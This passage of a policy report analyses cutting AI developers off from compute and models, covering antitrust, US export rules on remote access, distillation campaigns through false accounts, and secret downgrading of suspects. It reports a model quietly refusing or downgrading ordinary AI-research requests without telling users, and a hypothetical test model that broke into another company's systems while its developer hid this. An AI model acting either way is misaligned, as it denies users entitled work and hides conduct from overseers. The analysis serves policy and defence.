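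The Justice Department was more open to offering guidance. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that month that Stanley Woodward, who oversees the department's antitrust division, said it was considering updating a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks, although no AI company had yet asked for a meeting. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm's analysis, considers the 2014 policy a good model for sharing technical threats but less useful for agreements on capabilities or release dates. It advises companies to keep exchanges narrow, make their own decisions and consider whom the arrangement might exclude.

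Companies have less official guidance than they did a few years ago. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies were still revising them in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the damages that some registered research ventures and standards bodies can face. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes its protection as only partial, and the act wasn't written for customer bans.

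Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". In *Radiant Burners* (1961), for example, a maker of gas burners alleged that an industry association had denied it a seal of approval after tests influenced by its competitors, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its product. The Supreme Court let the case proceed.

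Guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements by the companies' executives and doesn't claim that their safety concerns are fake. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that a judge refused in November to separate SpaceX's part of the case. The court hasn't decided whether there was an illegal agreement, but suppliers considering a joint ban should expect plaintiffs to use their public statements against them too.

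### Three cloud companies and Tarn

Suppose three fictional cloud companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, control 30, 25 and 15 percent of the compute available for large training runs. Birch also sells a model that competes with Tarn's. A former Tarn employee tells all three that Tarn hid its test model's break-in.

Their managers hold a call and agree to close Tarn's accounts on Friday and not to take it back for a year. The agreement is explicit, the companies control 70 percent of something Tarn needs, and Birch would gain from Tarn's failure. A US court might condemn the agreement automatically, and even under the rule of reason the companies would struggle to defend it. In Europe, the Slovak banks' case would count heavily against them. Giving Tarn a hearing first or proving the accusation true wouldn't change much.

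Now suppose the managers never speak to each other. An independent body investigates and publishes the entry shown earlier. Alder ends Tarn's contract under its safety clause. Birch blocks new training runs until an outsider has reviewed Tarn's incident reporting. Cedar questions Tarn's new head of security and keeps serving Tarn, on condition that Cedar can inspect the incident logs every month. Each company records its reasons before the others announce anything.

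These decisions would be much easier to defend, and the differences between them are evidence that the companies didn't coordinate. Even if all three had ended their contracts, similar behavior alone isn't enough to support a claim of conspiracy under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). This defense would weaken quickly if Birch asked Alder what it planned to do, or if the three companies controlled the body that made the finding.

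Under the safer arrangement, Tarn can carry on training at Cedar if Cedar has enough free chips, and Alder and Birch can't lawfully press Cedar to join them. A government can close that gap by ordering every supplier to refuse a customer or get a license before serving it, as the United States does when it puts foreign companies on its Entity List.

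## Licensing rules that bar customers from rented compute

The US Commerce Department puts foreign companies and people on its Entity List when it considers them a threat to national security or foreign policy. Sending them controlled goods, software or technology usually requires a license, which the department can refuse. On November 23, 2026, it added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025.

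A supplier can check a list of names in minutes, but the government has to identify each company first. Megaspeed was listed about a year after Commerce handed over the case. A listed company can also continue operating under a new name. The list leaves a further gap for rented compute, because it restricts shipments, and a company that rents out computing time ships nothing to its customer.

A rule can instead cover a whole class of customers. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The 22 embargoed countries, which export lawyers call Country Group D:5, include China, Russia and Iran. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement applies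 to such companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A seller therefore needs a license to supply a Chinese company's new Malaysian subsidiary from the day it opens, even if officials don't know the subsidiary exists, but the seller has to find out who the parent is.

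### The suspended 50 percent rule

The Entity List currently has no such test for subsidiaries. BIS tried to add one in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which extends the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company in which they own at least 50 percent. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule counts indirect holdings and adds together the shares of different listed owners. If one listed company held 30 percent of a data center and another held 20 percent, the data center would need a license under the rule to receive controlled chips.

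The rule applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended it through January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Unless BIS acts again, the rule will then return unchanged. During the suspension, exporters still have to look into ownership warning signs, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The law firm links the pause to a trade truce in which China suspended its own limits on rare earth exports, so a subsidiary's access to chips depends partly on a negotiation about minerals, regardless of its own conduct.

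### What the remote-access rule requires

By the mid-2020s, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips were renting them in data centers in neighboring countries. BIS addressed this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, but companies must comply now. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI because of a presidential order.

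The rule requires a license to supply advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data center if the supplier knows that the data center gives or will give covered companies more than a set amount of computing power. A company is covered if it meets the headquarters test for chip sales. A supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the data center does or will do this.

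The rule binds chip sellers and anyone who holds the chips later. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of a chip that sits lawfully in an overseas data center and never moves. If the operator starts renting it to a restricted customer, BIS may regard the change of use as a new transfer that needs a license. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chip.

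The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because the chips inside them have not been exported. The rule therefore doesn't stop a Chinese developer from renting chips in Virginia that it can't rent in Malaysia, according to an analysis in National Law Review (2026). A bill introduced in June, the Cloud Security Act, would let American cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

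Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a data center may also need a license to serve an unrestricted customer if that customer trains or helps train AI models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. The condition on providing models could be difficult to apply. For example, a Singapore developer might serve thousands of businesses from one cluster, and its data center would have to estimate how much of the cluster's capacity went to Chinese ones.

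The limit is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, at one data center or across "linked" ones. Data centers are linked if physical or digital networks let them work as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. An operator can't stay under the limit by splitting one customer's chips among linked data centers. It is less clear whether an operator has to combine the TPP of separate customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rented 300 Nvidia H100 chips, each would be under the limit at about 4.7 million TPP, but together they would exceed it at about 14.2 million.

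#### Questions and warning signs

A chip seller has to ask a foreign data center how it checks its customers, and keep the answer in case BIS asks for it. The checks should establish whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets this as requiring sellers to look at control as well as ownership, so it isn't enough to find that no Chinese company holds a majority stake.

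If the data center won't or can't answer, the seller has what export lawyers call a red flag, or warning sign. BIS then presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the problem before going ahead. This gives sellers a strong reason to ask, because they can't defend a sale by saying that the data center told them nothing. Sellers that ship without a license must also tell the recipient that a later switch to restricted customers would require one.

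Data centers may have trouble getting the information because their existing contracts may not require customers to reveal who uses their products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects some operators to renegotiate those contracts.

#### Existing services and exemptions

A data center that was already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, and applying by then is not enough. BIS hasn't defined "significant" here, although it probably means more than the 12 million limit. An operator that continues without a license after the deadline faces "future export restrictions", so it could lose its supply of new chips.

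BIS exempts computing power that covered companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products in an online shop or videos in an app, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. This exemption is the only part of the test that depends on what the customer is computing. It applies only if the arrangement is reported to BIS and the system can't generate new content, so a chatbot that writes a shop's product descriptions would not qualify.

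BIS reviews all other applications case by case. It can also tell a company that it needs a license for a particular customer or destination, even if the class rule does not yet cover it.

A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries. The requirement doesn't apply to recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight says a new license requirement also applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

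### How much computing power the limit allows

TPP is a score for a single chip. BIS multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The limit applies to the sum of the scores of all the chips a covered customer can use:

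- 757 H100s score 11,984,824, just under the limit.
- 758 H100s score 12,000,656, just over it.

Customers reach the limit with fewer chips when the hardware is newer. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or four racks of its GB300 system, would exceed it.

At full speed, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, they would perform 3.0 × 10^17 per second, or about 2.3 × 10^24 in 90 days. They would need about 386 days to reach 10^25, the number of training operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Reaching the FRONTIER Act's figure of 10^26 would take more than ten years.

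These times depend on utilization and, even more, on the number format. At the 34 percent utilization that Heim and colleagues used in one estimate, reaching 10^25 would take about 454 days. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but its TPP stays the same because the numbers are half as long. A developer that could do all its training in 8-bit at 40 percent utilization would reach 10^25 in about 193 days.

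The limit is far below what a frontier developer would rent. The customer with 40,000 chips in the earlier example would be renting about 53 times the limit if the chips were H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and predicts that it will affect more companies than the AI Diffusion Rule's license-free allowance, which was more than twice as high.

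There are reasons to set the limit low. BIS wants to stop covered companies from running advanced models as well as training them, and a few hundred chips can run a capable model for many users. The limit also applies to capacity at any one time, not total use, so a customer could keep 757 H100s busy for years. A developer could also rent from several suppliers. Ten unconnected data centers with 750 H100s each would provide 7,500 chips, enough to perform 10^25 operations in about 39 days if the developer could make them work together efficiently. The sites would then probably count as linked, but each operator might see only its own share of the work.

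### The dispute over legal authority

BIS had advised cloud companies that export controls did not cover computing services, because providers do not send users goods, software or technology. WilmerHale describes the new rule as a significant exception to this guidance, which companies have widely relied on.

Congress has tried to give BIS explicit power over rented compute services. Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024) explained that the law at the time let the government control exports of chips but not foreigners' remote access to them. The bill it covered died, and a new version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The new bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and has not become law. BIS had supported the legislation, apparently because it thought it needed the extra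 authority.

BIS can answer that the rule controls chips, which are clearly within its power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the agency restrict exports and transfers of controlled items for particular uses, and serving a Chinese developer is a use. An unpassed bill is also weak evidence about existing law, since Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

This argument is strongest for new shipments and for operators that take on new Chinese customers. It is weaker for a data center that was already serving Chinese customers on November 19 and continues to do so, because it isn't shipping anything or changing how it uses its chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition a license would lift in that situation. That may be why BIS threatens these operators with future restrictions on chips.

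More surprisingly, BIS says that its 2023 control on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China already covered some remote use. In its view, the control applied if such a company was the only or main remote user of a data center, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power. BIS says companies that broke the requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", although many presumably thought that renting out compute was legal.

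This older control and the new one use different tests, so a supplier has to apply both:

| H100s in the data center | H100s rented to a Chinese developer | 2023 control, as BIS interprets it | New control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 (60%; 9.5 million TPP) | License needed | Below the limit |
| 20,000 | 2,000 (10%; 31.7 million TPP) | Below 50% | License needed |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", but the wording of the original controls gives BIS some support. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) described one of them as covering chips sent "to or for" companies from embargoed countries, and "for" is broader than "to". If an operator buys chips to fill a data center for a single Chinese tenant, it is reasonable to say it bought them for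 that tenant.

But BIS's own guidance suggested that customers could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, and members of Congress understood the rules the same way. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, who introduced the Cloud Security Act, said as late as June 2026 that such rentals were still allowed. Moolenaar chairs the House committee on China and would be expected to know about a ban. BIS would therefore have a hard time penalizing an ordinary cloud company for rentals before November 2026, especially one that had followed the published guidance.

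There are also signs of disagreement within the administration. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own rules, and WilmerHale sees the statement as evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule.

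Legislation could settle the question of authority for the future, but it wouldn't show that renting was already illegal in 2023. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were considering parts of the AI OVERWATCH Act for the annual defense bill, and that the act's updated text would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

### A careful Chinese developer and a careless American one

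Suppose two developers each want to rent 2,000 H100s from a data center in Norway. One, based in Shanghai, publishes a safety framework, passes an outside audit every year and reports its incidents on time. The other is the fictional developer Tarn, which in this example is American and has hidden the fact that its test model broke into another company's systems. The data center needs a license to serve the Shanghai developer but not to serve Tarn.

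BIS deliberately restricts customers by nationality because it wants to keep computing power away from foreign militaries and intelligence services, and fears uses such as weapons development and cyber-espionage. A developer's testing record does little to address that concern if its government can demand its help. Nationality is still a crude measure, because the rules treat a Chinese hospital chain training a model to read scans the same as a military contractor, at least until somebody applies for a license.

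The rule would fail as a test of safety practice, both for the developers it restricts and for those it doesn't. Officials could consider an applicant's precautions when reviewing a license, but only developers caught by the headquarters test would have to apply, and Tarn would not be among them. The Shanghai developer can't leave the restricted class by improving its testing, because the only sure way out is to have a different parent or headquarters.

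### Rewriting the rule to test safety

Parts of the rule would work well for safety. A chip seller could ask a data center whether its largest customers had current safety audits, just as it now asks who owns them, and an unexplained refusal to answer could count as a warning sign. Most of the other elements would have to change:

| Element | November 2026 rule | Version that tests safety practice |
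|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | Companies with headquarters or a parent in a covered country | Any developer planning a frontier training run |
| Threshold | 12 million TPP of capacity | Total training operations, such as 10^26 |
| What the supplier checks | Ownership and control | A current license or audit report |
| Exemption | Recommender systems | Work that can't produce a frontier model |
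| Way to regain access | A license, or different ownership | Correcting the fault and passing a new review |

The change in the third row is the hardest to make, because no US agency certifies safety practice. Until one does, two chip sellers might read the same audit report and give a data center different answers.

BIS has some experience judging conduct. Its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China requires customer screening, security procedures and independent testing of the chips, according to the Federal Register. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened BIS's validated end-user program to foreign data centers in 2024. The program included on-site inspections, according to Capacity. The November rule abolished the data center program.

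Those inspections would be a useful model because they covered what an operator did as well as who owned it, but a safety inspector would also have to visit the developer.

Even a rewritten rule would not apply to most American developers if it remained an export control. When Tarn rents chips in Texas, nothing leaves the country, and BIS has no transfer to license. Congress would have to create a domestic licensing power to cover that rental, and the Remote Access Security Act wouldn't provide one because it concerns access by foreigners.

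## Keeping excluded customers out

A developer excluded by a supplier or a government can get around the exclusion by returning under another name, which breaks the supplier's terms and sometimes the law, or by lawfully getting what it needs elsewhere. Better detection helps against disguise, but it doesn't stop a developer from openly moving to another supplier or buying its own chips.

### Returning under another name

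The best-documented cases of excluded customers disguising themselves involve distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic says several Chinese developers did this with Claude, using intermediaries and false accounts to get around its ban on Chinese customers. That ban and Anthropic's ban on building competing models both apply regardless of how carefully a developer tests its AI.

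According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, are much higher. They cover periods of different lengths, so the daily averages are easier to compare:

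| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | About 20,000 |

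These add up to about 190 million exchanges. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported an earlier accusation, in which Anthropic told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Those shouldn't be added to the total, because the periods overlap.

Bans and publicity did not stop the campaigns. In February Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. In July it counted 80 times as many in two weeks, although better detection may explain some of the increase. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts.

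All these numbers come from a company that competes with the developers it accuses. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, treats the February and June figures as the supplier's allegations. OpenAI, a second supplier, has described something similar. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, concerns an operation that began in early July, and OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

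The US government supports the accusation. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's brand outside China. The agencies say that these companies have been copying American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

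The agencies' list only partly matches Anthropic's. It includes StepFun, which Anthropic's September report does not accuse, and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the report does accuse. Some of the advisory's dates also can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. This may just be careless editing, but a company facing exclusion based on the advisory would be entitled to ask about it.

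China rejects the charge. Its Ministry of Commerce said on September 9 that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. An embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", Shepard reported. China also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Moonshot had said in July that its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes.

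The ministry's point about neutrality doesn't answer the accusation, because Anthropic and the agencies also call distillation legitimate when the copied model's owner allows it. They object to doing it without permission and through false accounts. The ministry's complaint about missing facts is harder to settle, since most of the evidence is in the suppliers' own logs.

### Identity checks, shared intelligence and blocking

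The agencies advise American AI companies to detect suspicious use, share intelligence about it and alter the answers that suspected copiers receive. They also recommend stronger identity checks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

Anthropic already requires proof of identity from some accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those that don't provide it. This makes each false account more expensive. But an identity check only shows who opened an account, and somebody else may be using it a month later, so the supplier has to keep monitoring its use. That use can be hard to interpret, because heavy, constant activity on a new account might come from a copying campaign or from a start-up whose product has just become popular.

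Sharing intelligence helps because a campaign spread across several suppliers can look small to each of them. Anthropic says other companies had seen the same actors, which helped it identify some of those behind the February campaigns. A warning also makes it harder for a banned party to start again with another supplier. But sharing intelligence also spreads mistaken suspicions, as a shared exclusion list would.

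Blocking seems to have worked better in the autumn than closing accounts did in the spring. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on October 12, 2026, cites early evidence suggesting that new safeguards cut the amount of Claude's reasoning harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. This reasoning, which Claude writes out before it answers, is especially useful for training another model. Attempts did not necessarily fall by the same amount.

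Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that Anthropic measured this itself and doesn't know how long the defenses will hold. But people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

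Blocking excluded customers also affects honest ones. Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate is the share of legitimate requests blocked, a business that sends 50,000 requests a day could lose up to 50. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so the business might pay for answers it never received. Several developers had to change their software to fit the new restrictions. Anthropic also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens (fragments of text) in traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

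### Secretly worse answers

The most troubling advice is to give customers suspected of copying a model worse service without telling them. According to Help Net Security, a supplier could vary the style of its answers, reach the same correct result by different reasoning, limit how deeply the model reasons, or send the customer to a less capable model. It could also alter the answers themselves once it has confirmed a malicious campaign.

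The argument for secrecy is that a copier that sees it has been banned will know to change its approach, as apparently happened with the traffic from Alibaba's accounts. A copier that doesn't know it has been caught may spend months training on poor data.

When a supplier secretly downgrades suspected accounts, the customers it wrongly suspects don't know either. Suppose it downgrades 1,000 accounts and is right about 95 percent of them. The other 50 belong to honest customers, who pay full price for worse work. One might be a company that uses the model to check hospital software for errors. It would probably blame its own instructions or conclude that the model wasn't very good, and it might miss an error that the model it paid for would have caught. It also can't appeal the downgrade, because the supplier never told it.

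Secrecy also hides the mistakes from the supplier. After an open ban, some of those 50 customers would complain, and the supplier would learn that its test was catching the wrong people. After a secret downgrade, hardly anyone complains, so a bad test can look accurate.

Safety research is at particular risk. An outside researcher who unknowingly tests a weakened model might report that the real one can't do something dangerous when it can. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and third-party evaluators about changes to a model, but a supplier can only tell those it knows about, which probably leaves out a graduate student working alone.

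Anthropic has already tried hiding limits from users and abandoned the practice. In June 2026 researchers noticed that its new model, Claude Fable 5, was quietly refusing some requests for help with building AI or passing them to a weaker model. The documentation didn't mention this, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. The limits applied to certain kinds of work, regardless of who the customer was or how safely they worked. After a backlash Anthropic apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the limits but promised to tell users when they applied.

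Three months later the agencies recommended secrecy against distillers. The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was with the researchers in June, who were ordinary customers, because a distiller with false accounts is already deceiving the supplier. But some of Anthropic's reported success came from measures that customers can see, such as blocked requests and account bans, so a supplier may not need secrecy.

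A supplier that uses hidden measures should keep its answers correct while it only suspects a customer. It should have a person confirm the suspicion before going further, and it should set a date for telling the customer and refunding them if the suspicion was wrong.

### Going elsewhere lawfully

Most excluded customers do not need to disguise themselves. Cursor, for example, risked losing models that handled only about 5 percent of its traffic, and other suppliers were eager to serve the rest.

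Substitutes for leading closed models are now quite good. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests, put Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158, according to SCSP. Many leading Chinese models also have public weights. The Tribune reported that a US government testing center judged one of them, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. A developer that loses access to Claude can install such a model on rented chips, and the model's maker can't revoke that access.

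If Anthropic is right that copying other models through distillation helped build the Chinese substitutes, stopping it should eventually make those substitutes worse and exclusion more effective. SCSP cautions that test scores can't show how much of the substitutes' gains came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering, so nobody knows how much worse they would get.

Open weights also help a developer that is short of compute. Mint's 2025 article *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes how Moonshot's Kimi K2 ran so slowly after its launch that the company publicly acknowledged the problem. Limits on compute had made it harder for Moonshot to serve its users, but because the weights were public, American hosts such as Hugging Face could offer those users the same model on chips that Chinese companies had trouble buying.

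Replacing training compute is harder, but a developer can keep using chips it already owns, buy from another manufacturer or rent abroad. Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to The Business Times. Renting in Europe instead of Asia doesn't by itself avoid the November licensing rule. The rule doesn't restrict an American developer like the fictional Tarn, so Tarn could still rent abroad if every cloud company at home refused it over safety.

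The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend processors. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around them. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough training capacity. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. He thinks Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than their rivals on overseas data centers with Nvidia chips.

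### Delays at Moonshot and Zhipu

The clearest sign that exclusion can hurt a developer came a week after the licensing rule took effect. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The person said that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall and that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at its usual pace K4 would be due around January 2027.

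This is a forecast from one unnamed person, and it depends on a complete cut-off that hasn't happened. Moonshot has reportedly already lost a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center.

Zhipu had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One of Reuters' sources blamed part of the delay on safeguards against distillation and said the new limits on compute could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing and much smaller model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

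The two kinds of exclusion seem to affect different stages of model development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation works faster, because developers use copied answers to refine a model they have already trained. Losing rented compute does more damage to the next flagship model, which first needs a very large training run. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could later leave Chinese developers less vulnerable to such restrictions.

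None of this shows that one cloud company could have a similar effect by dropping an unsafe developer. The licensing rule applies to data centers in many countries at once and excludes developers by nationality.

### When the threat of exclusion works

A simple model shows why substitutes matter so much. Suppose a developer must meet a safety standard to keep its access. Let C be the cost of meeting the standard, V the value of access, S the value of the best substitute, and p the chance that a breach leads to exclusion.

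If the developer meets the standard, it keeps its access and ends up with V − C. If it refuses, it has a chance p of being left with only S, so it loses p × (V − S) on average. It therefore meets the standard when

C < p × (V − S).

Say that compliance costs $20 million, access is worth $100 million and half of all breaches lead to exclusion:

| Value of the substitute (S) | Average loss from refusing | Choice when compliance costs $20 million |
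|---|---|---|
| $70 million | 0.5 × 30 = $15 million | Refuse |
| $60 million | 0.5 × 40 = $20 million | Either |
| $30 million | 0.5 × 70 = $35 million | Comply |

The threat is weaker if excluded developers have lawful alternatives, which raise S, or can return in disguise, which lowers p. If half of them could return unnoticed at no cost, p would in effect fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Even the developer with the poor substitute would then refuse, because refusing would lose it only $17.5 million on average. Lawfare published doubts in the spring that the US government's plan against distillation would frighten Chinese developers, which amounts to saying that their expected loss was small.

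When S is high, a government can add a different penalty. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions on Chinese companies that steal intellectual property. In the first row of the table, adding a $20 million fine to exclusion would raise the average loss from $15 million to $25 million, enough to change the developer's choice.

Wrongly excluding developers that meet the standard also gives them less reason to meet it. If a compliant developer still has a chance q of being excluded, the condition for complying becomes C < (p − q) × (V − S). When q is 0.1, the developer with the $30 million substitute expects to lose $28 million more from exclusion if it refuses than if it complies. This is more than the cost of compliance, so it complies. When q is 0.25, the difference is only $17.5 million, which is less than the cost of compliance, so it refuses.

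A nationality rule is the extreme case, because the careful Shanghai developer faces the same restriction whatever it does about safety. Then p equals q, the right-hand side is zero, and the incentive disappears. Secret downgrading also weakens the incentive, because a developer that doesn't know it is being punished can't change its behavior in response.

The model doesn't account for change over time. Exclusion gives a developer a reason to invest in substitutes, so S may be $30 million this year and $60 million three years later, when the threat no longer works. Exclusion also doesn't undo what a developer has already gained. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distill gives China's AI industry lasting gains.

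It also assumes that the supplier can tell compliance from a good imitation. If a convincing but empty safety report costs $2 million, a developer may buy that and skip the $20 million of real work. And suppliers don't know C, V or S. If they ask, a developer has an incentive to exaggerate the cost of compliance and the quality of its alternatives.

### Side effects

A supplier that excludes a customer stops seeing what the customer does. Anthropic argues in its September report that AI companies see threatening uses of AI that governments can't. In one case, a researcher in a state-backed program used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports, and Anthropic learned a good deal from them about biological research with possible military uses. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its regional rules, so it could no longer follow the researcher's work through those accounts.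 A cloud company likewise stops seeing how a developer uses compute when the developer moves to its own data center.

The counterargument is that a supplier can't keep monitoring a customer without continuing to help them. Anthropic evidently thought stopping the help mattered more, at least in that case. A supplier can save its records and share what it knows before closing the account. With an unsafe developer, it may not have to choose, since it can cap large training runs and still monitor the smaller workloads.

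Exclusion can also push customers toward less careful suppliers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable 5, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which its staff thought less well guarded. Reuters' source says Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta. An unsafe developer seeking compute would presumably do the same and end up with whichever cloud company screened its customers least.

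The risk that excluded customers will move to a less careful supplier is a good argument for common minimum standards, but a weaker one against excluding anyone. A careful supplier's precautions would achieve very little if it kept every dangerous customer for fear of losing them to a careless competitor. Zhipu also had to settle for its second choice. But one of the two models it settled for was Anthropic's own, so a supplier should start by closing the gaps between its newest model and its older ones.

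The objection about power is harder to answer. A few companies control the best models and most of the large clusters, and each new ground for exclusion gives them more say over who may build AI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that after Fable 5's hidden limits came to light, Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Anthropic sells to many of the companies it competes with, so even a safety rule made in good faith can favor its own products.

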